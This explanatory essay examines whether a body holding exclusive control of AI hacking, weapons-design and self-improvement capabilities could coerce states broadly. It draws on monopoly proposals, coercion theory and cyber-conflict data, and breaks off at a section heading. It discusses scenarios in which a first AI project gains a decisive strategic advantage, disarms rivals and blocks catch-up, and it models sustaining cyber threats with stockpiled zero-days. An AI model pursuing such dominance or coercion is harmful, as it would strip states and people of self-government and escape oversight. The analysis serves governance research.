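# Whether exclusive control of the most dangerous AI capabilities confers broad coercive power

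## The claim that a narrow monopoly still gives power over everyone

Under a narrow AI monopoly, one body alone develops or uses a few AI capabilities that its founders consider too dangerous to spread, while everyone else remains free to build the rest. The capabilities most often discussed are breaking into almost any computer system, designing weapons of mass destruction, and using AI to improve AI. Supporters hope to lower the risk of catastrophe without giving one body control of all AI. Critics reply that limiting the monopoly to these three capabilities does little to limit its power, because whoever alone holds them can coerce anyone on any issue.

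A body, here called the holder, has exclusive control of a capability if it can use the capability, or decide who uses it, and nobody else has an equivalent. Its narrow charter is the set of founding rules that limit it to a few named capabilities and purposes. Coercive power is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, by threatening to make them worse off. It is broad when it works on many targets and on matters unrelated to the capability. A target is any person, firm or state that the holder could pressure. A holder that could make one state close a bioweapons laboratory by threatening to wreck its computers would have coercive power. That power would be broad if the holder could also use the same threat to dictate tax law or the choice of allies to that state and most others.

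### The proposal and the reason for it

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, set out the clearest proposal for a narrow monopoly in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (January 2026). An international project would have a monopoly only on training runs (the long computations that produce models) that both exceed a set size and aim at AI with certain capabilities. These are the ability to meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, and the ability to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build large models for cancer screening or forecasting. MacAskill thinks enforcement is feasible because so few firms can afford runs of that size that the project could place its own supervisors inside them. He is less sure that any list of restricted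 capabilities would cover every dangerous one, or that outsiders could not retrain a permitted model into a forbidden one.

MacAskill's list does not name hacking. Hacking became central to the debate in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. The three-capability monopoly therefore combines MacAskill's proposal with that later debate.

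Earlier proposals were much broader. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed allowing advanced AI development only at a single secure facility, with a global moratorium on all other AI development above a suggested threshold of 10^24 arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about twenty times that many, according to the figure in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), so the moratorium would have covered models already in public use when the proposal was written. It would have exempted specialised systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection.

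Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, examine an "International Monopoly" and trace the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to put all uranium and thorium, including the mines, under an international authority. They see a practical advantage in a monopoly that controls an essential input, such as advanced chips. It can use less intrusive inspection than a treaty limiting what states may do with their computers, which needs inspectors who can tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one. They do not endorse the idea outright, and conclude that it is too soon to say which form of governance is most feasible.

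The motive behind all these schemes is the fear that one bad holder may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and his co-authors worry about "destruction-dominant" technologies, which can cause large-scale destruction and have no defence. If these spread, one sociopath could do enough damage to make control a matter of life and death. The risk also rises with the number of holders. Suppose that each holder has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, through malice or carelessness, and that the holders fail independently of one another. With one holder the yearly risk is 1 per cent. With fifty it is 1 − 0.99^50, or roughly 40 per cent. This assumes that a sole holder would be no more reckless than each of the fifty, which critics of monopoly would dispute.

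### Who would hold it

The holder of exclusive control could be a company, a state or an international body. A company has already held it in part. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* describes a private firm deciding who may use a capability on which the United States government has come to depend. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at every kind of mental work) into one project under its direct control. The line between company and state is blurry because, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out, governments can take over the decisions that matter, such as who keeps a model and when it is released, long before they take over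 the firm. An international body could be global, as Hausenloy and his co-authors wanted, or an alliance. Belfield favours a partnership of the United States, its allies and the companies.

Who holds the monopoly affects how much power it gives them. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), ask which kind of first AGI project could become a de facto world government. They rate a private company least likely, because its own government starts with far more force and can seize it. Other countries might restrain a single state by threatening war or by cutting off parts needed to make chips. A coalition would be harder to restrain from outside, since it could contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful rivals. They still prefer a coalition, because its members can oppose one another if one of them turns authoritarian.

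### What the three capabilities could do

Decisive hacking would mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in nearly any important system faster than its owners can repair them. Part of this capability already exists. The trade publication Capacity reported that Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A holder could use such flaws to spy, to shut down banks or power grids, or to take over machines. The 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack, unlike other forms of warfare, can let the attacker take control of the victim's military power as well as disable it. An attacker could seize more of an army's power if that army relied heavily on automated weapons.

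AI for weapons design would shorten the search for pathogens, poisons and devices that nobody has yet made. Emery-Xu and his co-authors open with the case of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers had an AI system search for toxic molecules instead of medicines. Within hours it had produced 40,000 candidates. Some were known nerve agents such as VX, and the software predicted that many others would be far more toxic. Someone would still have to make and deliver these substances, so a holder with designs but no factories or missiles would have less to threaten with than one might expect from the number of candidates.

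Self-improving AI, which can do the research that produces better AI and so shorten the time to the next improvement, gives power less directly. MacAskill expects progress to become super-exponential once AI fully automates this research, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that if two groups follow the same exponential curve and one started earlier, the ratio between their capabilities stays fixed, whereas on a super-exponential curve it grows. Purely as an illustration, suppose capability grows as 1/(10 − t), with t in years, and the leader is one year ahead. At the start, the leader is about 11 per cent more capable than the follower. After eight years it is twice as capable, and half a year later three times as capable, though it is still one year ahead.

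The extreme case is what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and to keep doing so. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the first project to reach superintelligence might rapidly build its own army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from catching up. They call this speculative and acknowledge that bottlenecks might slow progress and competitors might soon close the gap. Still, their scenario is a problem for the narrow proposal, because MacAskill's charter would reserve automated AI research for the holder, and he names that capability as the main reason AI could concentrate power so intensely.

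### The critics' argument in five premises

The critics' case is scattered over many texts, most of them about monopolies wider than MacAskill's. Reconstructed from several writers, it has five premises:

1. HARM: the holder can gravely hurt anyone.
2. NO ESCAPE: targets cannot block the harm, match the capability or punish the holder in time.
3. CREDIBILITY: targets believe that the holder would strike if they refused.
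4. BREADTH: the threat works on matters unrelated to the capability.
5. CHARTER FAILURE: rules against use do not remove the first four.

If all five premises are true, the holder has broad coercive power whatever its charter permits. A defender needs to refute only one. The premises can also be true for some targets and not others. A holder might be able to hurt most states but not the largest, or might frighten a small firm that cannot retaliate, but not a nuclear power.

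Support for HARM comes mostly from writers on general AI systems. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) cites the philosopher Friederich's view that people with a near-monopoly on AGI that does what they want may have power far superior to anything today's technology provides, and adds that plausibly no human can be trusted with such power. The paper stipulates an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity, so HARM is true by assumption for such a system but still has to be shown for a body that holds only hacking tools and weapon designs.

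*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a first developer who permanently establishes dominance over everyone else. In *Locked Down* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that whoever controls the best AI can use it to watch for competitors catching up, monitor the world's advanced chips and pull further ahead. They can therefore protect their control in a way that was never possible with the printing press. Emery-Xu and his co-authors mention a crude counter-measure, which is to put the monopoly's data centres where any major power could credibly threaten to bomb them.

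Critics have said least about whether targets would believe the holder's threats. Many of their scenarios involve disarming rivals or seizing their systems, which requires no threat. MacAskill and Hadshar come closer to addressing the question when they imagine a project that manoeuvres others into doing what it wants without military force, but they do not explain why the others would give in. The ability to do harm is not enough to make a threat succeed, since a target may well doubt that the holder would cut off a country's electricity over a dispute about fishing quotas.

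Critics defend BREADTH by arguing that control over one thing spreads to others. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think it quite possible that an actor with a decisive strategic advantage would rewrite the rules of international order. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, who accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, sees a smaller version of this in AI companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he writes that an institution that controls access to the frontier can come to see itself as the technology's governor. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, written after the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, raises a similar suspicion about the state, that measures against AI risk may double as political leverage over industry. Both cases concern the power to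 grant or refuse permission rather than a threat to attack anyone, so they support BREADTH only indirectly.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives the plainest account of CHARTER FAILURE. The paper argues that competition forces a company to sell its services widely and exposes it to rivals with the skill to catch it cheating. A single project would be constrained only by policies, which are easier to reverse. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a project "from ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power". The worry is old. Hobbes held that whoever can limit a sovereign must have even more power than the sovereign. Emery-Xu and his co-authors add a second way for a charter to fail, in which a state or group of states captures the body even though it keeps its rules.

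These critics hold different positions. Hadshar and Davidson call centralisation "probably net bad" but stress their uncertainty. Konwinski wants a well-funded public research commons. Leicht expects governments to tightly restrict dangerous AI regardless of what anyone argues, and would divide the resulting authority among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. The essay *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* makes a deliberately one-sided case against a single dominant project, but concedes that such a project may still be the best option because many developers could find it harder to agree on safety standards.

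### Two replies

One reply separates custody, the physical or technical possession of a capability, from the right of use, the recognised authority to use it against someone. Its defenders reject CHARTER FAILURE because, they say, a rule on paper may be easy to ignore, but a holder cannot ignore a lock to which others have the keys. MacAskill describes a possible design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). If the technique proves feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among nine founding countries, and decrypting them would require the consent of two thirds, which is six. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If such locks work, CREDIBILITY weakens as well, because a target has less reason to fear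 a holder that cannot act alone. Emery-Xu and his co-authors report a related hope, aimed at HARM, that an international monopoly might lack the physical means to make itself a global hegemon, much as a scientific agency has no missiles. Neither arrangement rules out six founders agreeing to threaten another founder or a country outside the project.

The other reply is that NO ESCAPE is false. It relies on distributed defences, which many independent parties own and run, so that no single body can switch them off. A hospital that has fixed a flaw in its software is at little risk from an attack on that flaw, whoever holds the attacking tool. Anthropic itself, in a statement that Capacity quotes, said that no one organisation can solve these security problems alone and assigned roles to other software companies, volunteer maintainers and governments. MacAskill's proposal would let companies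 outside the monopoly develop protective uses of AI, and would pay them to do so.

How far this reply holds depends on who gets the tools and which capability is at issue. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, reports the complaint that Anthropic's restricted release gave Mythos to a small group of mostly American firms and left systems elsewhere exposed. Just Security, a law and policy journal, observes that AI that finds software flaws can be used to fix them almost as readily as to exploit them, and that other dangers may need a different response. A software patch can reach millions of machines within days, but protection against a new pathogen takes vaccines, masks and clean air, which somebody has to make and distribute before the outbreak.

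## Coercive power and what makes it broad

In many of the critics' scenarios, the holder disarms its rivals or takes over their machines. The economist Thomas Schelling would have called that brute force rather than coercion. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes taking something from making its owner hand it over. Brute force succeeds when it is used, and it requires being stronger than the opponent. Coercion relies on the power to hurt, which works best when held in reserve, because the victim gives in to avoid harm still to come. The victim must expect that harm, be able to avoid it by giving in, and lose less by giving in than by suffering it.

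Force can achieve only what needs no help from the victim. A holder could wipe a laboratory's computers without anyone's cooperation, but to change a country's tax law it needs legislators to vote for the change. A threat might make them do so, and Schelling thinks threats can potentially compel anything a victim is able to do. He compares them to a grip that makes a man walk to jail by hurting him if he resists and easing if he walks. If he were knocked out instead, somebody would have to carry him. The power to hurt is therefore more versatile than strength, which gives some support to the critics' fourth premise, BREADTH.

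Most philosophers who try to say exactly when coercion has taken place start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. Suppose a holder wants to keep a state from expelling its inspectors. On Nozick's account it coerces the state if and only if:

1. the holder aims to keep the state from choosing to expel them;
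2. the holder communicates a claim to the state;
3. according to the claim, the holder will respond to an expulsion in a way that makes expelling them less attractive than letting them stay;
4. the state finds the claim credible;
5. the state does not expel them;
6. part of its reason is to make the holder's response less likely.

Condition 5 means that a threat the target ignores is not coercion. Kiener reports in *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most theorists agree, though some count the attempt itself as coercion. The dispute matters less for coercive power because that is an ability. A holder has it over a given target, on a given demand, if its threat would succeed. The threat need not be in words. Schelling recalls that in 1847 the American army did not have to tell the Mexican government what it could do to Mexico City, because it had bombarded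 Veracruz a month earlier.

### Deterrence and compellence

In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling divides threats by what they demand. Deterrence aims to stop someone from acting, while compellence, his own term, aims to make someone act or give something up. The deterring side makes its preparations and waits, possibly forever. It can threaten harm far out of proportion to what it is protecting, because it doesn't have to carry out the threat if the threat works.

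Compellence is harder than deterrence because the threatening side has to make the first move, set a deadline and explain how much would satisfy it. The demand "go back" is less clear than "stop where you are" because it doesn't specify how far. Often the threatening side must start the punishment and keep it up until the target acts, so it needs a punishment it can sustain for that long. A large bomb is poorly suited to this because few will believe a threat to use it unless the target moves, and once it has gone off, the target can't prevent the damage by complying.

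Both kinds of threat also need assurance, the target's belief that it will be spared if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stop only if he expects to live if he stops. A deterring side provides this assurance every day it holds its fire, but a side that demands a one-mile retreat has more trouble showing that it won't then demand another mile.

A holder enforcing a narrow charter would need both deterrence and compellence. Warning a state not to open a bioweapons laboratory is deterrence, while making it close a working one is nearer to compellence, as Schelling says of any threat against conduct already under way. Nearly all the abuses critics fear, such as dictating tax law or the choice of allies, are compellence. A holder able to do enormous damage would thus be better placed to prevent attacks on itself than to run other countries' affairs.

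### Harm, withheld help and the baseline

Slow pressure avoids some of these difficulties. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army, which depended entirely on American supplies, would get no more until it left. The message was safe to send because no shots had been fired, and Schelling reports that it worked.

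It is less obvious that Truman threatened to make France worse off, since he may only have declined to keep helping. The answer depends on the baseline, the situation we compare his proposal with. Nozick took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A robber who says "your money or your life" would make his victim worse off than that, so he is making a threat. A travel agent who withholds a holiday from a customer who won't pay leaves the customer no worse off, so the agent is only making an offer.

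"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two can conflict. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat him. In another of Nozick's examples, a drug dealer who normally charges an addict $20 now demands an unpleasant favour as well. This is a threat compared with the usual sale, but arguably not compared with what ought to happen, since the dealer arguably should not be selling him drugs at all. Nozick resolved such conflicts by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so both proposals count as threats.

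The same dispute arises when a holder withholds help. Suppose it alone can design treatments for new pathogens, and will supply them only to states that vote with it at the United Nations. If it has always shared treatments freely, the new condition is a threat by the standard of what usually happens. If it has never shared them, the condition is an offer, unless it had a duty to share. Oddly, years of sharing would therefore give the holder a way to make threats.

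The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that whether withholding something is coercive depends on how badly people need it. In an example quoted in *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, settlers come to an oasis expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. Then, perhaps because a second spring dries up, the owner of the remaining spring can make them do whatever he wants. Hayek called this a clear case of coercion. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard objected, in a text carried by Mises Daily, that Hayek mistook a refusal to exchange for coercion. Ronald Hamowy objected, in Liberty Fund's *Hamowy’s Critique of Hayek’s Concept of Freedom*, that Hayek's terms cover too much. Under them, a host who invites a socially ambitious guest on condition that he wash the dishes would be coercing him if the guest cares enough about being there.

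Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, looks at how the person in need became dependent. In one example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, abandons him on an island and offers him a miserable job there. The island's other factory owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Both exploit the worker, but Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper is keeping him from something better. He is also inclined to think that a trader coerces a sick customer if he quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an outrageous price. If the trader's penicillin is by chance the only stock to escape destruction, he exploits the customer without coercing him.

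This test suits an AI monopoly well, since it would be more like the cornered market than the lucky survivor. Under MacAskill's proposal, a state that needs the project's help may have no other supplier because the project's founders banned any others. Two of Zimmerman's qualifications give the founders some defence. First, the better alternative must have been feasible, so the ban takes nothing from a state that could neither have built the technology nor found another seller. Second, intentions can matter. Zimmerman thinks a prosecutor who brings a serious charge because he can prove it does not coerce the defendant by later offering a plea bargain, but one who brings a weak charge to frighten the defendant does. Founders who set up a monopoly to prevent pandemics look more like the first prosecutor, at least until they use the monopoly for another purpose.

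### When a target gives in

The baseline settles what to call the pressure, but a patient who will die without the treatment may give in whatever philosophers call it. Whether a target yields depends on what it expects to lose. Let H be the harm it would suffer in an attack (or from losing help), and C the cost of complying. Let q1 be the chance that the holder attacks if the target refuses, and q0 the chance that it attacks even if the target complies. Refusing then carries an expected loss of q1 × H. Complying costs C and still leaves an expected loss of q0 × H. A target that wants to lose as little as possible yields when

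(q1 − q0) × H > C.

The left-hand side is the largest loss the target would accept to avoid the threat. In the examples below, the target loses 10 by complying.

| Situation | q1 | q0 | H | Worth of the threat | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target doubts the threat | 0.05 | 0.01 | 100 | 4 | refuses |
| Target believes the threat | 0.30 | 0.01 | 100 | 29 | yields |
| Target believes the threat but not the assurance | 0.30 | 0.25 | 100 | 5 | refuses |
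| Target believes both but has good defences | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 8.7 | refuses |

This condition is a simplification. A frightened government might give up far more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of ruin, and a proud one might count humiliation as part of C. The condition also doesn't settle whether the pressure is grave enough to count as coercion. Zimmerman is unsure whether someone who pays $199 to keep ink off his $200 blazer has been coerced, even though paying saves him a dollar.

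In the third row, the target refuses because complying would hardly make it safer. Such failures may be common. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) puts the success rate of coercion by strong states at only a third, and argues that coercion often fails because targets expect punishment whatever they do. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021) explains how strength can cause this problem. Because a stronger state can fight at less risk, others more readily believe its threats but are also more likely to doubt that it will stop at one demand.

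In a March 2018 experiment, 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. Versions of the story differed in which side was militarily stronger in the region and in whether China had kept or broken an earlier island deal with Vietnam. When China was stronger, participants found its threats more believable and its assurances less so. A record of keeping the earlier deal made the assurances more believable. Participants were most willing to give way when they believed both the threats and the assurances. Because they were members of the public imagining a crisis, the size of the effects may be a poor guide to how governments would respond, but the direction casts doubt on the assumption that more power always means more coercive power.

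Cebul and his co-authors are concerned mainly with further demands after the target complies. These raise C rather than q0, which covers only attacks. A target in the second row would accept a single demand with a C of 10. But if it expects two more like it, C rises to 30, which exceeds the threat's worth of 29, so the target does better to refuse at the start.

The defenders' two replies change different terms in the formula. A charter that forbids attacks lowers q1, the chance of attack after a refusal. If q1 falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the threat in the second row shrinks to the one in the first. Defences lower H, the harm from an attack, and in the second row they defeat the demand once H is below about 34. Small demands can still succeed under either remedy. A threat worth 4 can still force a target to comply when complying would lose it 3, and if complying would lose it only 1, defences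 would have to cut H below about 3.4 to protect it.

A charter can also make threats stronger. Suppose it allows the holder to attack states that break a ban on bioweapons and reliably protects states that keep it. This lowers q0 while leaving q1 high, which moves a target from the third row to the second. The charter is meant to have this effect for the ban itself. For demands about tax or trade, it has to lower q1 by convincing targets that the holder would not or could not attack over them.

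The holder's own losses from an attack also affect q1. Once a target has refused, an attack may no longer win what the holder wanted, and its main benefit may be to frighten others. Suppose the holder would lose 40 by attacking, through retaliation, lost members and spent weapons, and would gain 2 for each onlooker it frightens. It should let the refusal pass if there are ten onlookers, for a gain of 20, but attack if there are thirty, for a gain of 60. A holder with many potential targets thus has more reason to make an example of one, which favours the critics. A charter can reduce the incentive to attack by adding to the holder's losses, for instance by providing for the expulsion or defunding of a holder that attacks without permission. Being able to attack with few losses can also be a disadvantage to the holder. Cebul and colleagues report an argument that American threats persuade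 less because the United States loses so little by using force that a threat is weak evidence of its resolve.

### Many targets, many demands, long duration

Coercive power can be broad in how many targets it reaches, how wide a range of demands it supports and how long it lasts. Power that is broad in one of these ways is not always broad in the others.

How many targets a holder can coerce depends partly on how many it can attack. Suppose it can attack only five of a hundred states before the others respond, and it picks them at random from those that refuse its demands. A state again loses 100 if attacked and 10 if it complies. If all hundred refuse, each runs a 5 per cent risk of attack and expects to lose 5, so refusing is better. If only ten refuse, each runs a 50 per cent risk and expects to lose 50, so complying is better. The two choices are equal when fifty refuse. Targets that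 cannot count on one another to refuse may therefore all give in, even though the holder could never have punished them all. Software that can attack thousands of systems at once would weaken the protection that targets get from refusing together.

Two American political scientists, Robert Art and David Baldwin, disagreed about how far a threat extends across different demands. They argued over the fungibility of force, meaning how easily a state can turn military strength into results in other fields. Money is highly fungible, since the same banknote buys bread or a haircut. In *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, Art (1996) argued that force is more fungible than its critics allow. Its effects can spill over, when military protection shapes economic or political life without anyone making a demand, and a state can deliberately link force to another issue in order to bargain.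 American protection of Western Europe is an example of both, since it gave allies the security to integrate their economies and gave Washington bargaining leverage over money and trade.

Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999) that it makes little sense to call a state powerful without saying over whom and about what, and that tools that work well on one matter may be useless on another. Art answered in the same issue of *Security Studies* with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999).

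Baldwin's point fits the compliance condition because q1 depends on the demand. It is higher when the holder wants to stop the release of a pathogen than when it wants a trade concession. Art's mechanisms show that strength in one field can still matter elsewhere, but they give the critics only limited support. Spillover involves no threat, so it is influence rather than coercion. American linkage usually works by putting an ally's protection in doubt rather than by threatening to bomb the ally, so it is closer to Truman's supplies than to an attack. To establish BREADTH, critics therefore need evidence for each kind of demand and cannot infer it from the size of the weapon.

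Making many demands at once also weakens assurance. Schelling recalls using the vague threat of his own anger on one of his children, until another child ruined it by pointing out that "Daddy's mad already". A state that faces demands on trade, voting and defence, all backed by the same threatened attack, gains little by conceding on trade alone. The holder could attach a separate, limited penalty to each demand, but only if it has harms that it can apply in small doses and stop when the target complies.

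The passage of time can help either side. Targets can repair their systems, find other suppliers or form alliances, all of which reduce H. The holder can build a record of leaving compliant states alone, which reduces q0 and makes its next threat more effective. It can also use what Schelling calls salami tactics, making a series of demands that are each too small for anyone to fight over. A target that would refuse to give up 30 at once might agree ten times to give up 3, if it treats each demand as the last.

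### Three test cases

A blackmailer who knows one damaging secret has coercive power only over the people it could harm, but he can demand many different things from them. If the victim is a finance minister, the blackmailer might even influence tax law. He loses this power once the secret is out, whether he publishes it or the minister confesses. His assurances are also weak, since he cannot easily prove that he has destroyed every copy. Blackmail also poses a problem for purely moral baselines. Reporting a real crime to the police is legitimate and leaves the criminal no worse off than he deserves to be, yet Kiener notes that some theorists class a threat to report it as illegitimate when the threat has no proper connection with what the blackmailer wants.

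The sole supplier of an antidote can pressure anyone who has been poisoned to do almost anything, because few demands are worse than dying. He may lose little by refusing to sell, so his threat is credible. Under Zimmerman's test, he is coercing his customers if he caused the poisoning or shut down rival suppliers, and otherwise he is exploiting them. His power comes closest of the three to being broad, but it covers only people who have been poisoned and lasts only as long as they need the drug. It ends after one dose if that dose is a permanent cure, but if patients need a dose every month, he can keep making new demands until someone else learns to make the drug.

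A state that dare not use its only superweapon, because the weapon would devastate its own territory too, has very little coercive power relative to the weapon's destructiveness. If the weapon would do 10,000 units of harm, and the target sees a 1 in 2,000 chance that the state would fire it over a trade dispute and no chance if the target complies, the expected harm from refusing is 5 units. That is not enough to win a concession that would harm the target by 10. The same weapon may deter an invasion, because a state facing destruction has less to lose by firing. The critics' best answer is that small changes in the target's estimate can reverse the result. If the target raises its estimate to 1 in 500, perhaps because the state's leader seems reckless, the expected harm from refusing rises to 20 units and conceding becomes the less harmful choice.

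## Exclusive control of hacking and code-breaking

Hacking looks far better suited to coercion than a superweapon that would devastate its owner's territory. An attacker can target one ministry, increase the damage gradually and stop when the target gives in, which is close to what Schelling thought compellence needs. Yet states have won few concessions by hacking one another. Some, but not all, of the reasons for this would disappear if a single body held a large private stock of software flaws, so the record is only a partial guide to the critics' HARM and CREDIBILITY premises.

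### Why threats to hack persuade poorly

Revealing how a hack would work may make that method permanently unusable, whereas parading tanks does not weaken them. Suppose a holder threatens to shut down a state's customs computers unless it lifts a tariff. If the holder names the flaw it would exploit, the state's engineers can repair it before the deadline. Naming only the computers still tells the engineers where to look and gives customs officers time to print paper forms. If the holder says only that something unpleasant will happen, the state has little reason to believe it, since anyone can say that.

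In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) examined the usual requirements for coercion, including clear communication, credibility and reassurance. They concluded that cyber operations coerce poorly on their own but can add to other kinds of pressure. They thought hacking was most promising for wearing down an opponent's forces, blocking its plans or disabling its leadership. In Schelling's terms, these uses are closer to brute force than to coercion.

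The attacker often cannot predict the damage either. Writers for War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, count limited harm and unpredictable effects among the weaknesses of cyber threats, though they stress that coercion is hard by any means. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the United States hacked North Korea's missile programme before and during test launches but failed to halt it. Damage can also spread beyond the target. A 2012 directive from President Obama required officials to weigh the risk that an operation would affect partner countries or harm Americans.

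Much of the damage from hacking is temporary, since engineers can often restore data from backups and restart machines within days or weeks. This reduces H, the harm in the compliance condition, but it also lets the attacker offer to undo the damage. Ransomware gangs rely on that offer. They lock a firm's files before selling the key, so the victim already knows they are willing to attack. A gang that wants its next victim to pay also has a reason to hand over the key. Ransomware shows that hacking can coerce firms that cannot work without their files, at least when the demand is for money. A government facing a demand to change its alliances would lose much more by complying, and it usually has more ways to resist.

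An intruder who wants something more lasting than a payment, such as the end of a tariff, has a harder time convincing a state that giving in will end the threat. A state can watch an army withdraw from its border, but it has no comparable way to confirm that hackers have left its networks. If it lifts the tariff, the same hackers may still be inside when the next dispute begins.

### What states have won by hacking

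The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness began gathering evidence systematically because they thought alarming predictions about cyberwar rested on too few cases (*How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, 2018). Their Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which they maintain with Benjamin Jensen, covers pairs of rival states such as the United States and China. Each entry is an operation by one state against the other, and may include thousands or even millions of separate intrusions. The researchers sort operations into disruption (such as defacing websites or flooding them with traffic), espionage, and degradation, which aims to damage or destroy the target's systems. They also record whether the target made a concession and whether it retaliated.

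In *Cyber Strategy*, a talk about his book with Jensen and Maness, Valeriano (2018) reported that all three kinds of operation usually fail to win concessions. In their later paper for the Cato Institute, he and Jensen counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, of which only 11 (4 per cent) appeared to produce even a temporary concession. Most of the 11 belonged to long American counter-espionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia. In all 11, the attacker also used other means, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats, so the hacking may have contributed little.

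The 4 per cent figure probably understates how well hacking coerces, because it counts spying as failed coercion even when the spies only wanted documents. Degradation attacks are a better comparison for a holder of decisive hacking. They made up about 15 per cent of the operations, or roughly 40. Even if all 11 concessions came from those 40, the success rate would be about 27 per cent, which is still below the one third that Pauly gives for coercion by strong states generally. The true rate for degradation attacks may be closer to 27 per cent than to 4 per cent. A hostile review of the 2018 book at Comment Central quotes its claim that only costly degradation attacks tend to win concessions.

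Evidence from wars supports the same conclusion. *Invisible Digital Front* (2017) compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine and Syria, and included the crude, common attacks that earlier datasets often left out. The cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting.

These data cannot show how often a threat worked so well that no attack followed. They also leave out operations that stayed secret. The rivals in the dataset are mostly states with capable agencies of their own, and a small country facing the only body with a certain capability might behave differently from China facing the United States.

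Only about a third of the 272 operations drew a cyber response within a year, and most of those responses were minor. This helps the critics' case, because attackers had little to fear from retaliation in kind, which ought to make their threats easier to believe. But part of the explanation is that rivals often choose hacking because it is milder than the alternatives. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, for example, a wave of cyberattacks hit Turkish state banks and government websites. The Cato paper treats this as a substitute for a riskier military response. A target that sees an attack this way may conclude that the attacker wants to avoid a serious fight, which gives the target less reason to give in.

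### A holder with flaws to spare

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Ordinary states have a limited supply and risk losing each one they reveal, because it can then be fixed. Another article in War on the Rocks discusses how states might use zero-days to make cyber threats work, but notes that only a small, though growing, share of operations involves them. A holder with thousands of zero-days, and a machine that could find more on demand, could reveal some and still have many left to use.

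Suppose a target has a 90 per cent chance of finding and repairing any given flaw before the holder's deadline. With one flaw, the holder has a 10 per cent chance of still being able to attack. With 20 flaws that the target finds or misses independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. With 50 it is over 99 per cent. The holder could then reveal one flaw to prove that it has others, and lose little by doing so. It could also begin an attack, pause it while the target considered, and start again by another route. The holder could therefore sustain a threat that Borghard and Lonergan describe as perishable.

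The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the flaws are independent. If the target can take the customs system off the network, all 50 may become useless at once. If the target has a 60 per cent chance of doing that in time, the holder's chance of a successful attack cannot exceed 40 per cent, however many flaws it has. A flaw also only gives attackers access, and to cause a long blackout they need to know how the particular grid works and how quickly its operators can recover.

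A large stock of flaws does not assure a target that it will be safe if it complies, and may make it less confident of that. A target that patches one flaw after a demand knows that the holder can find another next month, so complying gives it little lasting safety. The target also cannot tell from the stock whether the holder would really attack over a tariff. The stock makes an attack easier and therefore more likely, but force that is easy to use is also weak evidence of resolve. Cebul et al. report this argument about American threats.

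If only one body can break into a certain kind of system, everybody will know whom to blame for an attack. That helps a holder that wants its demands taken seriously, but it also means that the holder cannot punish a state anonymously and that others may hold it responsible for accidents. Most states and companies use the same operating systems, so a holder that hides a flaw to threaten one country also leaves its own members exposed. This risk is small as long as nobody else can find the flaw, so it matters how long the holder's lead can last.

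### How long the Mythos lead lasted

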